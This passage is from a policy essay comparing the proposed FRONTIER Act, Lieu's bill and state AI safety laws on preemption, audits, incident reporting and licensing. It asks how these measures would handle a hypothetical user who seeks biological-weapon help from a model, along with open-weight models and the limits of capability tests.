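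As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override much of what the states have done. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the bill's pre-emption clause. The clause would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would displace state rules in the same areas, and the Senate negotiators also want to override state laws. Lieu's bill has no pre-emption clause.

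The FRONTIER Act would not preempt generally applicable state law, which includes most negligence law. A state law that made frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes is less certain to survive because it would target developers. But the Act's preemption clause covers only disclosure, audits and reporting, so a state could argue that it doesn't apply to liability rules.

Technology companies want one national standard. The head of their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December panel that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker against laws that apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million of revenue. The group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but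 this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

State officials and privacy advocates worry that Congress would replace strong state rules with weak federal ones, though Congress has so far been reluctant to override state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Bullock considers the broad June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework on frontier safety, but he concludes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping pre-emption of state law would make it do more harm than good.

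Trahan has since changed her position, and on 19 November she proposed a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Lieu also rejects a federal ceiling and wants his own bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Every pending bill lapses on that date, but Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will join the House leadership.

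### Where the client could have been stopped

Disclosure laws would affect the client in the running example only indirectly. The developer would have published a description of its safeguards before he opened his account, and critics might have shamed it into improving weak ones. But nobody could have held back the model or refused him access on the basis of that description.

His questions would probably not count as a reportable incident either. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical incidents covers stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model. The state laws use similar definitions. A developer that caught the client planning an attack could close his account without telling anyone, just as it can under its current terms. A duty to report serious attempts at biological misuse would give officials a chance to warn suppliers and laboratories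 before an attack.

An audit could have stopped him earlier if it had found that the developer's biological filters did not work or that nobody was checking customers. An Illinois auditor could report this if the developer's framework had promised those safeguards. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could also object if the framework had left them out. If the verifier found an imminent danger, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict the model's help with virology, though under Anthropic's draft the department would first have to persuade a judge.

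The emergency power in Lieu's bill would come too late, because the homeland security secretary could use it only after an incident, even though the developer might easily be able to suspend the client's account. If the incident were ten deaths from a contagious disease, shutting down the model could prevent someone else from using it in the same way, but it would not stop the disease from spreading. The developer could also argue that its model had done nothing unintended and that the client had caused the deaths.

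A licensing agency could have refused to approve the model before it was available to anyone, or required the developer to vet users who asked about dangerous pathogens. The Select Agent Program similarly requires a laboratory to satisfy officials before it may hold a listed pathogen. Licensing would still have failed if the tests had missed the model's ability to help, or if the client had lied well enough to pass the checks.

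These laws are less useful if the user is an honest researcher. The main biological provisions of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act refer to help with a biological weapon, and a researcher who misjudges a vaccine experiment is not making one. An accident could therefore kill millions without falling under either provision. A legislature could fix this by covering help with creating or enhancing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, whatever the user's purpose.

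### Objections and replies

Officials know less about a model than the company that built it, which was one of Shavell's main reasons for preferring liability to regulation. A detailed rule about how to filter biological questions could be out of date within months. The newer laws address these problems by requiring developers to explain their methods and by using outside experts. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to unredacted records and staff, and require them to file a new report within seven days of learning that an earlier finding no longer held. This would reduce the gap in knowledge, but the experts who understand the models best often work for developers or hope to, so the bill's conflict-of-interest rules could disqualify some of the people needed as verifiers.

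Critics of licences say they protect established companies, because a large developer can afford lawyers and tests that a start-up can't. Spending thresholds would remove much of this disadvantage. A start-up with less than $50 million of revenue would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's audits, and only the largest companies would need a licensed verifier. But the exemption brings back the problem Newsom raised, since a small company could build a specialised biological model that was more dangerous than a large chatbot. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that model, although somebody would have to test it first. That burden seems easier to justify for biological design tools than for AI in general, because fewer companies make them and the tests can concentrate on a short list of dangerous abilities.

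Open-weight models pose a more serious problem. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model and bind other people who knowingly worked with the developer to evade it, but it could not delete copies from thousands of private computers. Lieu's bill covers only systems that a company offers as a service. Licences and pre-release tests can work on open models because they come before publication, but a mistake at that stage is permanent. An American law would also have little effect on a foreign developer that published its model from abroad. Users would still need DNA and a laboratory to make a pathogen, so controls on those may matter more as the best free models improve.

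The tests are uncertain predictors of a model's danger. The largest trial with laboratory novices was inconclusive, so an official who read it as proof of safety might approve a dangerous model. An official who relied on written biology tests might instead block a model that gives little practical help. The FRONTIER Act's definition adds another problem, because evaluators would have to decide whether a model's help was publicly available. This would be hard to decide if the model assembled and corrected information from 50 published papers, which a skilled specialist could have found but the model's user could not.

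Negligence suits depend on the same evidence, but a jury would see it only after an outbreak. A regulator that is uncertain about a model's risks can, for example, first let vetted biologists use it for six months while evaluators study how much it helps them, then allow wider access if the results are reassuring. If they aren't, far fewer people will have used the model than after a general release, and the developer will still control every copy.
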